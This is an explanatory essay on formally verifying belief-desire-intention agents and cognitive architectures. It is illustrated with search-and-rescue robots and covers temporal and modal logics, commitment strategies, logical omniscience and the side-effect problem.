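# Cognitive agents as multi-agent systems, and how their beliefs, goals and intentions complicate verification

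## Beliefs, goals and intentions in software, and what verification means

An agent is a software or robotic component that perceives an environment and chooses its own actions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents and the environment they share. Engineers have tried agents as decision-makers in spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes the typical arrangement, in which conventional control software runs the tight loops between sensors and motors, and an agent above it manages the long-term goals, often in place of a human pilot or operator.

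Many of these are cognitive agents, whose behaviour people program or describe in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. Verification means gaining assurance that a system meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do. For a cognitive agent, someone has to decide whether that statement should mention beliefs, goals and intentions, and if so, how to check it.

### Mental states as program data

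The most widely used model for programming cognitive agents is belief-desire-intention, or BDI. A belief is information that the agent holds about itself, other agents or the environment, and it may be incomplete or false. A desire is a state of affairs the agent would like to bring about, and a desire that it pursues is a goal. An intention is a goal that the agent has committed to and selected a plan for. The agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at one moment make up its mental state. In a BDI program they are entries in data structures, so using these terms doesn't require a view on machine consciousness. For example, a robot's belief that it is in the corner of a grid might be the line `at(0,0)`, and the robot drops the belief when its program deletes the line.

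The agent receives information as percepts, which come from its sensors or from messages. Its know-how is stored in a library of plans, which the programmer usually writes in advance. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* that a plan typically has three parts: a trigger, which is the kind of event that makes the plan relevant; a condition that must hold before the plan may start; and a body of actions and subgoals.

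The model began in philosophy. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s, in which beliefs and desires lead a person to form intentions, and the intentions directly cause the action. An intention differs from a desire because it involves commitment. Someone who has decided to take the train stops weighing alternatives and starts planning the rest of the day around it. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* cites Bratman's 1987 work alongside an implementation from the same year, Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS). In the early 1990s Yoav Shoham proposed agent-oriented programming, a style of programming based on mental states.

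Meanwhile, logicians built formal logics of belief, desire and intention, but agent software increasingly diverged from them. Rao (1996) attributed this to the amount of computation needed for automated reasoning in such expressive logics, and observed that working systems tended to represent the three attitudes as plain data structures. He proposed AgentSpeak(L), a small language abstracted from PRS, and defined exactly how its programs run. Jason, a widely used agent language, extends it.

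### One turn of the execution cycle

An interpreter is the program that runs the agent. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, describe in five steps what a typical BDI interpreter does:

1. An event occurs. It may come from outside, as when a percept changes a belief, or from inside, as when a running plan posts a subgoal. A new goal counts as an event too.
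2. The interpreter collects the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event.
3. It tests the condition of each relevant plan against the agent's current beliefs. The plans that pass are the applicable ones. If there are none, the event fails, and so does any plan that posted it.
4. It selects one applicable plan and executes the body step by step. A subgoal in the body is a new event, for which the cycle starts again.
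5. If a step fails, the whole plan fails, and the interpreter looks for another applicable plan that it has not yet tried. The event fails only when no such plan remains.

Their example is an agent that wants to go home. Plan A, which applies if the agent believes a train is imminent, is to walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, and walk home. Plan B, which applies if it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle, is to cycle home. Plan C, taking the bus, always applies. If the agent picks the train and finds at the station that the trains are late, Plan A fails at its second step. The interpreter then tests the conditions again, and if it is raining, only the bus is left. If the bus drivers turn out to be on strike and the rain has stopped, Plan B becomes available, although it was not when Plan A failed.

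When a plan fails, the steps already taken are not undone. An agent that turns to the bus is at the railway station, and one that turns to the bicycle is at a bus stop, where the bicycle may or may not be. Plan B's condition, as written, does not check this. The effect of a plan therefore depends on what the agent has already tried, and a plan that works as a first choice may not work as a third.

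Other languages handle failure differently. Jason posts a failure event, and the programmer writes a plan to deal with it. The languages 3APL and 2APL let the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one.

Percepts need some processing before the cycle can use them. In the procedure that Bordini and colleagues give, the interpreter compares the current percepts with the stored beliefs. It adds any percept that is not yet a belief and deletes any belief that the percepts no longer support, and each change raises an event. Taken literally, the procedure would also delete any notes the agent had written for itself, so a working interpreter has to track which beliefs came from the sensors.

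An agent may also have several intentions at once. The interpreter stores each as a stack of plans, with the plan for the current subgoal on top. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) divides the AgentSpeak cycle into nine steps, from processing messages to clearing finished intentions. Choosing a plan for the latest event is separate from choosing which intention to advance, so beliefs can change between two steps of the same plan. The interpreter tests a plan's condition when the plan starts, and the condition may no longer be true when later actions run.

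### Two rescue robots

The discussion uses a small example from Dennis and colleagues throughout. An earthquake has brought down buildings, and a person is buried somewhere on a three-by-three grid. A searcher robot moves from square to square, and its sensors detect the person only when both are in the same square. A lifter robot waits for a message with the person's location, then goes there and clears the rubble. Both programs are written in Gwendolen, a BDI language. The searcher starts with the goal of being able to leave the area, which it can achieve only by coming to believe either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

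Here are five of the plans in plain words.

| Robot | Trigger | Condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Goal: be able to leave | It believes it is at some square, has no belief that a person is there, and has another square still unchecked | Record this square as empty, record the other square as its position, move there |
| Searcher | Goal: be able to leave | It believes that it and a person are at the same square | Record that it has found someone |
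| Searcher | New belief: it has found someone | It believes it is at some square | Send the lifter the person's position, record that it sent the message |
| Lifter | New belief: a person is at a certain square | None | Adopt the goal of freeing the person |
| Lifter | Goal: free the person | It believes it is at the person's square and has no belief that the rubble is clear | Lift rubble |

When the message arrives, the lifter adds the content to its beliefs. That addition is an event that triggers the plan that adopts the goal, and the new goal is also an event. Once the interpreter has selected a plan for the goal, the lifter has an intention to free the person.

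The lifter's last plan in the table contains no loop, but the robot keeps lifting because a goal of this kind in Gwendolen stays active until the agent acquires the matching belief, here that the person is free. Each time the lifter has moved some rubble and the goal is still unmet, the interpreter selects a plan for it again, until the sensors detect that the rubble is clear and a different plan applies. In the five-step cycle above, by contrast, an event is settled once a plan for it runs to its end. Anyone verifying a BDI program has to know which rule its interpreter follows, because the rule is not written in the plan.

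The robots' beliefs also come from different sources. The searcher's belief that a person is in its square can come only from its sensors. Its program writes the belief about its own position, and does so before sending the command to move (the lifter's program does so afterwards). If the motors then jam, the searcher believes it is in a square it never reached, and may record that square as empty. Gwendolen also treats a missing entry as the absence of a belief, so "has no belief that a person is there" is true both of a robot that has looked and seen nobody and of one whose sensor has failed.

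### Stating what the robots must do

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For agents, it usually concerns whole runs, where a run is one complete history of the system from its start. Even this example has many possible runs. If the program doesn't fix which square comes next, the searcher can visit nine squares in 362,880 different orders, and the lifter can receive its message at different times.

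Temporal logic is a notation for properties of runs. Its operator □ means "always", and Dennis and colleagues use it in this requirement on the searcher, where B stands for "believes":

`□ (B_searcher can_leave → (B_searcher found ∨ B_searcher area_empty))`

At every moment, if the searcher believes it can leave, then it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The operator ◇ means "eventually":

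`◇ B_lifter free(human)`

At some moment, the lifter believes that the person is free. A single moment that violates it refutes an "always" formula, but no finite part of a run can refute an "eventually" formula, because the awaited moment may still come. Both formulas are about what the robots believe. Without the B, `◇ free(human)` would mean that the person under the rubble is actually free at some moment.

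Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. The US standards agency NIST defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. Its *validation* entry requires the same kind of evidence about the requirements of a specific intended use. The online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge describes verification as checking that the engineers built the system right (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as checking that they built the right system (*Validation (glossary)*). A lifter that took a month to free the person would satisfy the "eventually" formula, as would one that wrongly believed it had succeeded. A verifier could approve both, and the fault would lie in the specification.

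An agent can also achieve its goals without meeting its specification. Winikoff and Cranefield imagine a traffic controller that achieves a goal by setting every signal at a junction to green, which is wrong behaviour even though the plan succeeded. If an accident has blocked the only useful bridge, a controller that fails to route cars across it has still behaved correctly.

Verification methods fall into four families, which differ mainly in how many runs they cover. Model checking automatically searches all runs of a finite model, and either produces a run that violates the property or establishes that the model has none. Program model checking applies the same search to the program that will run, so there is no separate model that might differ from it, but it is typically much slower. Deductive proof derives the property from axioms and rules about the program, often with a proof assistant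 that checks each step. It can establish more general results than model checking, such as a property that holds for grids of every size, but it takes skilled people a lot of time, and the result is only as reliable as the axioms.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with the specification. A failed test shows that there is a fault, but a pass shows only that this run was correct. Runtime monitoring checks a property of a single run as it happens. A monitor can detect a violation of an "always" property immediately, perhaps early enough for someone to step in, but it establishes nothing about other runs. It also cannot detect that an "eventually" property has failed unless the specification adds a deadline.

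## How a cognitive system comes to be described as a multi-agent system

People call a cognitive system a multi-agent system for three reasons. It may be a team, in which several cognitive agents share an environment and exchange messages, as the two rescue robots do. It may be one machine whose designers have separated the component that makes decisions from those that sense and move. Or it may be a single mind modelled as a society of simpler agents. One robot can fit all three descriptions. The lifter belongs to a team, its decision-making program is separate from its motors, and a designer could build that program from smaller agents. A verifier has to know which description applies, because it determines where the beliefs are and how the system can be divided into parts to check separately.

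### Teams that exchange messages

Jensen's *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* uses the term "cognitive multi-agent system" for a system of agents that incorporate concepts such as beliefs and goals. Programmers usually write these agents in a special-purpose language such as Jason or GOAL, and each agent has its own mental state. Jensen models a GOAL agent's mental state as a list of beliefs and a list of goals. The beliefs must not contradict each other, and no goal may be logically impossible or already follow from the beliefs. GOAL has no separate store for intentions, so anyone specifying an agent's intentions must first define them.

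The natural place to divide a team for verification is at the messages between its agents. A verifier can check the lifter alone by assuming that any message may arrive at any time, and can check separately that the searcher sends the right location. The result for the lifter then holds whatever program the searcher runs. But neither check establishes that the message arrives. The searcher's record of having sent it is one of the searcher's own beliefs. If the radio fails, both robots can follow their programs correctly and still fail to rescue the person under the rubble.

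Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that safe agents can form an unsafe system. He cites a fleet of autonomous vehicles that blocked an intersection for hours. Each vehicle followed its programmed logic, and no single vehicle could clear the jam. Verifiers therefore have to specify and check properties of the whole team as well as of each member.

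The term can also make a result seem to cover more than it does. Jensen assumes that only the agent itself changes its mental state, so every action has a predetermined effect. The lifter doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it starts work when a message from another robot adds a belief. A proof that relies on the assumption is about one agent working alone, even if people use the language to program teams.

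### One machine with a deciding agent inside it

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, takes radiation readings at waypoints and keeps its distance from the storage drums. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next. The sensors and motors have their own software, and a component called the Explainer answers operators' questions about what the rover did.

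Suppose the rover is heading for waypoint B when its sensors detect something ahead. Software processes the raw data, and the agent uses the result to form the belief that there is an obstacle. The rover then goes to waypoint C instead. Only the BDI agent has mental states in this example. A neural network that classifies camera images has no stored beliefs or goals, although its output may become one of the agent's beliefs. The Explainer stores the agent's beliefs alongside the sensor data, but only to explain the rover's decisions.

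Strictly speaking, the rover contains one agent and several other components. Some researchers use "agent" more loosely. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020) recommends a multi-agent architecture inside a single AI system, in which each agent focuses on a particular skill and acts asynchronously. In that sense, the rover's vision software could also count as an agent, but it still wouldn't have beliefs that a specification could refer to.

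For verification, it is useful to divide the rover at the point where sensor data become beliefs. On the agent's side, a program model checker called AJPF can search the agent's code and establish, for example, that the rover will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Other methods suit the other side. The survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, lists AJPF studies of rescue robots, a satellite and pilotless aircraft, as well as studies that used logics of continuous motion to check surgical robots and the navigation of ground vehicles. Model checking the agent doesn't establish that its beliefs are true. If the vision software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the agent will choose the right response to an obstacle that isn't there.

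How a system is divided into agents also depends on how its components communicate. In the rover's design, all information goes to the BDI agent and the Explainer, and other components may communicate directly only if these two receive the same information. This makes explanations possible, but it doesn't give the agent control over everything the rover does. If engineers added a circuit that stopped the wheels whenever the bumper touched something, the agent would learn about the stop without having chosen it, so a proof about the agent's decisions would not cover that behaviour.

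### Minds as societies

Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* explains human intelligence as the product of many simple agents, none of which has a mind. *Where to find the mind* (2010) gives one of his examples, an agent called More, which decides which of two amounts is greater. More is itself a society of agents that compare different kinds of amounts in different ways, and those agents consist of further agents. An agent in this sense may do no more than a subroutine does. Any beliefs and goals would belong to the society as a whole, so a verifier would not find them by inspecting a single agent.

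Builders of language-model systems have taken up Minsky's idea. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) proposes societies of neural networks that communicate mainly in ordinary language. *A Concurrent Modular Agent* (2025) describes software for an android robot, ALTER3, in which separately prompted language models summarise memories, generate an internal dialogue or sense the environment. The models run asynchronously with no central controller, and the paper calls the result a practical realisation of Minsky's theory. These systems resemble Minsky's society of mind in their organisation, but a language model that can hold a conversation is far more capable than one of his agents, such as More.

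A simpler arrangement assigns roles to language models. A planner divides up the task, workers carry out the steps and a critic looks for mistakes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) formally defines each agent as an instance of a base model with a prompt that describes its role. The agents may all use the same base model. The definition also includes a rule that determines which agent responds at each step and what context it receives, and another that turns the transcript into a final answer. A verifier can divide the system at the messages, because software can record, block or replace them. But the planner and the critic may differ only in their instructions and context. If they share a base model, they may also share its errors, which makes the critic's approval weaker evidence than an independent check. Neither has a belief base. Even if the critic's context includes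 a statement that a file is missing, nothing guarantees that the model will act on it.

Some researchers describe a single model as a society. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examined models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. According to the paper, this text simulates a debate between perspectives with different personality traits and areas of expertise. Conversational behaviour increased in base models even when the researchers rewarded them only for accuracy, and models first fine-tuned on conversational reasoning improved faster than those first fine-tuned on monologues. A follow-up, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), reports that priming and amplifying the conversation showed that it is one cause of the models' advantage on hard problems.

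These experiments are evidence that the social description refers to something that affects performance, but they don't show how to divide the system into separate agents. One network writes all the voices into one stream of text, so a verifier can't take out the sceptical voice and test it as a separate program.

### Mental states in Soar and ACT-R

Cognitive architectures are another way to organise a mental state, besides BDI. Each is a fixed arrangement of memories and processes on which people can build agents for many tasks. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) compares two prominent ones. Researchers developed ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour and Soar mainly to build general AI agents, though they have used each for both purposes. In both architectures, the modules for perception, memory and movement run independently, yet Laird treats each whole system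 as one agent.

Working memory contains the current situation and the agent's goals and intentions. Declarative memory contains long-term facts, beliefs and experiences, and procedural memory contains know-how as rules. The architecture selects one action in each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people, whereas a BDI plan can set out a whole sequence of steps. When the agent doesn't know what to do, Soar records an impasse and opens a temporary workspace in which the agent tries to resolve it, whereas a typical BDI interpreter treats the lack of an applicable plan as a failure.

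The division between memories makes "the agent believes" ambiguous for a verifier. A fact in declarative memory doesn't influence the choice of action until the agent retrieves it into working memory, and the agent never retrieves a fact whose activation is too low. Activation is a number that reflects how recently and how often the agent has used the fact. If a lifter running on ACT-R stored the fact that a wall is unstable and hasn't used it since, whether the lifter believes the wall is unstable depends on which memory the verifier checks.

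Activation also affects behaviour, as does utility, a number that records how well a rule has worked. The agent's rules can't read or directly change either number. Two robots with the same facts, goals and rules may therefore act differently, and a model that omits these numbers could miss a run that violates the specification. Both architectures also learn new rules while they run, so checking the original rules does not necessarily cover the ones the agent will use later.

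### Sifakis on behaviour and cognition

Sifakis proposes an architecture with a single long-term memory at the centre of the agent. This knowledge base contains the agent's current picture of the world and of itself, its goals and abilities, the norms it must respect and the values it uses to compare options. Three modules use and update it. The perception module turns raw data into a description of the world. The reactive module predicts how the environment may respond to the agent's actions, and plans accordingly. The proactive module monitors the agent's own condition. If a car's battery falls below 15%, for instance, the module lists possible remedies, such as two charging stations and a return to base. It chooses one that is feasible and permissible, and passes it to the reactive module as a goal.

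Sifakis names four differences between his model and BDI. His agent computes plans at run time instead of retrieving them from a library, the model includes perception, the proactive module generates goals from the agent's internal needs, and norms constrain the planning. The difference over internal needs is partly a matter of what is built in, since a BDI programmer can write a plan that is triggered by a belief about a low battery. Planning at run time matters more for verification, because there is no fixed list of plans to examine. Sifakis acknowledges that the tree of possible futures grows exponentially, which limits full exploration to simple systems or short horizons. His architecture is a theoretical model, and he leaves open how to implement it.

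He also claims that an agent's trustworthiness has a cognitive side as well as a behavioural one. A behavioural property is one that people can define from a system's inputs and outputs, such as never entering a dangerous state. A cognitive property depends on how the agent decides. If an agent asserts that the Earth is flat, the assertion alone doesn't reveal whether it is lying or mistaken. Sifakis expresses dishonesty as:

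`says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)`

A verifier needs access to an agent's knowledge base to check whether the agent knows that p is false when it asserts p. Responsibility raises a similar problem. A car that runs a red light may know that its norms prohibit this, or it may not have the rule, and an observer at the junction would see the same thing in both cases.

The point about access is convincing, but the knowledge base only contains what the agent believes to be true. Suppose the searcher's knowledge base wrongly places the person at `(0,0)`, but the robot reports `(1,1)`, where the person happens to be. The report is true but contradicts the robot's belief, so whoever writes the specification has to decide whether it counts as dishonest.

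It is also less clear how often a verifier needs cognitive properties. Sifakis himself says that if developers give a machine norms that prevent it from running red lights, a failure to comply is a safety breach, which is a behavioural matter. The reason for the failure matters when someone has to repair the machine, because they would add the rule if it was missing but change the machine's priorities if it had overridden the rule.

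Sifakis doesn't think satisfying such formulas would make a machine responsible in the human sense, because a machine can't bear the consequences of what it does. He also argues that current AI systems don't expose their knowledge in the way these checks require, and criticises studies that infer cognitive properties from behaviour alone.

### When the description is the observer's choice

People can describe a machine in mental terms even if its designers stored no beliefs in it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defended this practice in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct if people do it conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what they know about its state. His best-known example is a thermostat, which people might describe as believing that the room is too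 cold, too hot or all right. He thought ascription was most straightforward when people understand a machine's structure, but most useful when they understand little of it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a related strategy, the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. This can work even when no one knows how the system operates inside.

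The boundaries between agents can also be a matter of choice. *Cognitive Development of the Web* (2015) describes two perspectives on the same boundary: we can look inside an individual and find a collective, or look at a collective and find that it acts like an individual.

A description of a system states a fact about its design when an engineer can point to the things the description mentions, such as separate programs, a channel between them or a list of beliefs. The division into agents may therefore be a fact about the design even when the mental states attributed to those agents are not.

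| System | Boundaries between agents or components | Mental states |
|---|---|---|
| Two rescue robots | In the design: separate programs that exchange messages | Stored in each robot |
| Waste-store rover | In the design: a BDI agent connected to other components | Stored in the BDI agent only |
| Language models with roles | In the design: separate prompts and contexts, possibly one base model | Ascribed |
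| Debate within one reasoning model | Drawn by the observer | Ascribed |

If the program stores its beliefs, a verifier can check whether `B_lifter free(human)` is true at a given moment by querying the lifter's beliefs. When an observer ascribes the beliefs instead, the verifier first needs a rule that links physical or computational states to beliefs, and any proof is relative to that rule. For example, a thermostat might be required to turn on the heating whenever it believes the room is too cold. One observer might say that it believes this exactly when it turns on the heating, which makes the requirement true by definition, so even a broken thermostat satisfies it. Another might say that it believes this when its temperature-sensitive strip has bent past a certain point. A thermostat with a corroded contact then violates the requirement, because the strip bends but the heating stays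 off.

When the boundary between agents exists only in the description, the supposed agents may share memory or network weights. A change intended for one can then alter the others, and results about each agent separately may not hold when they run together.

Stored beliefs also need scrutiny. A programmer could put an entry called `safe_to_lift` in the lifter's belief base without any of its plans using it. A model checker could prove properties of the entry, but the entry would have no effect on when the robot lifts.

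## What mental states add to the verification problem

People verify a conventional controller by comparing its outputs with its inputs. The specification of a cognitive agent may also mention what it believed, wanted and had committed to when it acted. This creates difficulties at every stage, from wording the requirement to counting the states a search has to cover.

### Reasons as well as actions

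Suppose the search robot leaves the disaster area while the person is still under the rubble. It may have visited all nine squares with a broken sensor and concluded that the area was empty. Or a programming mistake may have made it believe it could leave after three squares, without any belief about whether the other six were empty. The robot leaves in both cases, but only the second case violates the requirement that it believe it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

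Ordinary temporal logic can express when things happen but not what an agent believes, so logicians add an operator for each attitude. The formulas below use B for "believes", G for "has the goal" and I for "intends". Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling (2003), in *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, described attributing mental states to agents as the predominant approach to specifying them at the time.

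A requirement about when to give up can involve all three attitudes. If a slab is too heavy for the lifter, when may it stop trying? Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three commitment strategies:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes that it has achieved it or no longer believes that it can.
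- An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes that it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal.

Single-minded commitment to bringing about p looks like this:

`I(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable (I(inevitable ◇p) U (B p ∨ ¬B(optional ◇p)))`

"Inevitable" means true in every possible future from this moment, "optional" means true in at least one, and U means "until". This version of "until" also allows the agent to keep the intention forever.

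If the slab can't be moved, a blindly committed lifter would keep trying indefinitely, while a single-minded one would stop once it no longer believed it could free the person. If a lifter stops after ten attempts, an observer can't tell from its movements alone whether it followed either strategy, because that depends on what it believed when it stopped.

### Absent beliefs and false beliefs

Words such as "and" and "not" are easy to handle because the truth of the whole depends only on the truth of the parts. This isn't so for B, since whether the rubble is clear doesn't settle whether the lifter believes it is. If the lifter's beliefs are consistent, it may believe that the rubble is clear, believe that it isn't, or have no belief either way. All three are possible whether or not the rubble is clear, so the verifier must consider six situations instead of two for a single yes-or-no fact.

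People easily confuse `B ¬p` (the agent believes that p is false) with `¬B p` (the agent does not believe that p is true). Let p mean that someone is in a given square. A rescue service might require the searcher to record the square as empty only if it already believes that nobody is there, which is `B ¬p`, while the searcher's plan tests the weaker condition `¬B p`. If its sensors report people but never report their absence, the searcher violates the requirement each time it records a square as empty, even though it follows its program correctly.

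The distinction even affects what counts as a goal. The most cited logical theory of intention is in *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990). As *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) presents it, an agent has p as an achievement goal if it prefers that p will eventually be true and believes that p is false now. If a lifter's belief base contains nothing about whether the person is free, then by this definition the lifter doesn't have the achievement goal of freeing the person, even if the program lists that goal.

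Herzig and Longin proposed a definition of an achievement goal that only requires the agent not to believe that p is already true. They also changed the object of the preference, so that the agent prefers to come to believe p, because they reasoned that an agent can only drop a goal as achieved once it believes it has achieved it. For example, a searcher whose radio transmits but can't receive might believe that the lifter hasn't yet received its message and that it will never find out whether the message has arrived. The searcher can still have the achievement goal that the message arrives under Cohen and Levesque's definition, but not under the revised one.

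Beliefs may also be false, so `B p → p` is not a law of these logics. Rao and Georgeff add it as an extra axiom for agents they call competent. They prove that, under certain conditions, a committed agent will come to believe that it has achieved its intention, but they need the extra axiom to prove that it will actually achieve it. They acknowledge that real agents would struggle to satisfy this axiom, because it also covers beliefs about the future. They suggest limiting it to current beliefs or to beliefs about the agent's basic actions. But even a current belief can be false if a sensor is wrong.

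### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

To prove anything with these operators, a verifier needs an exact rule for when `B p` is true. The standard logics use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and count `B p` as true when `p` holds in every world that fits the agent's beliefs. Suppose the searcher believes there is one person on the grid, who isn't in any of the seven squares it has checked. Two worlds fit its beliefs, one for each remaining square. The person is absent from `(0,0)` in both, so the searcher believes `(0,0)` is empty. The person is at `(2,2)` in only one, so the searcher neither believes nor disbelieves that the person is there.

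Rao and Georgeff state the general rule relative to a world w and a time t:

`B p` is true at w and t if and only if p is true at t in every world that the agent considers possible at w and t.

An accessibility relation specifies which worlds these are. Goals and intentions follow the same rule, each with its own accessibility relation. An agent has p as a goal if p is true in all its goal worlds, and it intends p if p is true in all its intention worlds.

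Both standard theories place three constraints on the belief relation. The first requires that there always be at least one accessible world, which prevents the agent from believing a contradiction. The other two give the agent perfect insight into its own beliefs. If it believes p, it believes that it believes p, and if it doesn't believe p, it believes that it doesn't. Logicians call the resulting system KD45.

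The two theories differ over what a world is. For Cohen and Levesque, a world is a single line of events, and uncertainty about the future means that several lines are possible. An agent's goal worlds are a subset of its belief worlds. They define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action, so it has no accessibility relation of its own. In Meyer and colleagues' simplified version, an achievement goal is a persistent goal if the agent will keep it until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. A persistent goal is an intention if the agent also believes that it will bring about the result through its own action.

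Rao and Georgeff follow Bratman in treating intention as a separate attitude. They model each world as a tree of possible futures, whose branches represent choices still open to the agent. A goal world can be a belief world with some branches removed, and an intention world can be a goal world with more removed. Every belief world must have a corresponding goal world of this kind, so an agent can only have goals it believes it could achieve.

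The trees help with the Little Nell problem. A rescuer intends to save a girl in mortal danger and is confident of success. He therefore believes that she will be safe, concludes that nothing is left to do, and drops the intention. In a logic with a single future per world, a careless formalisation allows this reasoning. With trees, the rescuer believes only that she is safe on some branch. She may not be safe on others, so he has a reason to continue.

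### Logical omniscience

Under the rule for belief, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the derivation. Philosophers and logicians call this logical omniscience, and no real program has it. Suppose an agent believes p and also believes that p implies q. Both are true in every world it considers possible, so q is true in those worlds too, and the agent believes q. The agent also believes every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every world.

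Suppose the searcher has now recorded eight squares as empty and still believes that a person is on the grid. In every world that fits these beliefs, the person is in the ninth square, so according to the logic, the searcher already believes this. In the program, however, the belief exists only if a plan adds it or the interpreter derives it. If the specification requires the searcher to alert the lifter as soon as it believes that it knows the person's square, a proof that relies on the logic could conclude that the searcher sends the alert now. The actual robot drives to the ninth square first and sends no alert if its motors jam on the way.

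The result fits poorly with a theory of agents with limited resources. In Bratman's account, agents have intentions partly because they can't recalculate the best course of action at every moment, yet the logic gives them unlimited powers of deduction. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem and mention a partial remedy, a weaker kind of semantics that drops both closure under implication and automatic belief in logical truths. They kept the traditional semantics in their own paper, though. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) revised Cohen and Levesque's theory in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* to fix other faults, but reported that full logical omniscience remained.

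### The side-effect problem

Omniscience about goals and intentions leads to another difficulty. Someone who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. In Cohen and Levesque's framework, a short argument seems to show that she has at least chosen it:

1. She has chosen to have the tooth filled, so the filling takes place in all her goal worlds.
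2. She believes that fillings always cause pain, so in every belief world that contains a filling, there is pain.
3. Her goal worlds are a selection from her belief worlds.
4. There is therefore pain in all her goal worlds.

Cohen and Levesque use persistence to avoid the conclusion that the patient intends the pain. If she later stopped believing that fillings hurt, perhaps after learning about a new anaesthetic, she could drop the choice of pain and keep the choice of the filling. The pain would then not be a persistent goal, and so not an intention. Rao and Georgeff object that this doesn't work for a patient who never stops believing that fillings hurt. Creel and colleagues keep the persistence solution in their revised theory, but concede that it works "for the wrong reasons". The objection is strong, because whether someone intends the pain today shouldn't depend on whether she will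 learn about anaesthetics next week.

Rao and Georgeff solve this by loosening the link between the two sets of worlds. Every belief world must have a matching goal world, but some goal worlds may match no belief world. In one of these, the filling is painless. Pain is then absent from at least one of her goal worlds, so it isn't a goal, however firmly and permanently she believes it will occur. She can still plan for it by bringing a painkiller. However, her goal worlds may now include a situation she considers impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that goals are choices among the possibilities she sees.

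Their logic also keeps each attitude closed under implication. If an agent intends p and intends that p implies q, then it intends q. It also intends every formula that is valid in the logic. A verifier can therefore reintroduce the side-effect problem by accident. Suppose that lifting rubble raises dust, which could harm the trapped person, and the specification says the lifter must never intend to raise dust. If the verifier records the connection as one of the lifter's beliefs, the lifter can intend to lift without intending to raise dust. But if the verifier writes "lifting raises dust" as a background law that holds in every world of the model, it also holds in the intention worlds. The lifter then intends to raise dust whenever it intends to lift, which violates the specification.

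A different approach, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to Su and co-workers, replaces the accessibility relation for preference with a more permissive structure. An agent that intends to achieve p and believes that p implies q no longer has to intend to achieve q. But the logic also loses an inference that most people would want to keep, since an agent may prefer "the person is free and the wall is standing" without preferring that the person is free.

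### Theorems that need not hold of the code

A more basic problem with using these logics for verification is that a BDI program contains no set of possible worlds, and neither theory provides a way to compute one from the program's states. If people construct the worlds independently of the code, the model-checking result applies to those worlds and may not hold for the robot's behavior.

One of Rao and Georgeff's own theorems illustrates the gap. It states that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has achieved its intention. Applied to the lifter, the argument runs as follows:

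1. The lifter intends that the person will be free, and is blindly committed to this.
2. By the definition of blind commitment, it either comes to believe that the person is free or keeps the intention forever.
3. A further axiom, "no infinite deferral", says that every agent eventually gives up each of its intentions.
4. The lifter therefore comes to believe that the person is free.

The conclusion amounts to the requirement `◇ B_lifter free(human)`, and the reasoning is valid. But a real lifter under an immovable slab keeps selecting its lifting plan forever. It doesn't satisfy the axiom in step 3, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the requirement fails.

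The argument doesn't require the agent to lift anything, and Rao and Georgeff themselves note that the result is the same whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They offer a more useful theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about the goal while acting. They consider the second condition reasonable in a world without surprises, but a collapsed building is unlikely to be free of them.

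Singh had a similar complaint about Cohen and Levesque's theory. Creel and colleagues explain that in the original version, an agent's persistent goal could come true without the agent doing anything towards it, provided that the agent's beliefs about the goal were always correct and it never came to think the goal impossible. Singh also showed that, under the theory, an agent could not intentionally perform the same action twice in a row. An agent that intends an action has a persistent goal of having just done it, and an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal hasn't yet been achieved. An agent that has just lifted rubble believes that it has just lifted rubble, so its next lift can't be intentional.

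Creel and colleagues fix this by linking each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack's second chop is intentional because he expects it to deepen the cut. The lifter could likewise intend each lift as the removal of a different piece of rubble. But the plan in its program is only to lift rubble, with no expected outcome, so anyone applying the revised definition would have to add one.

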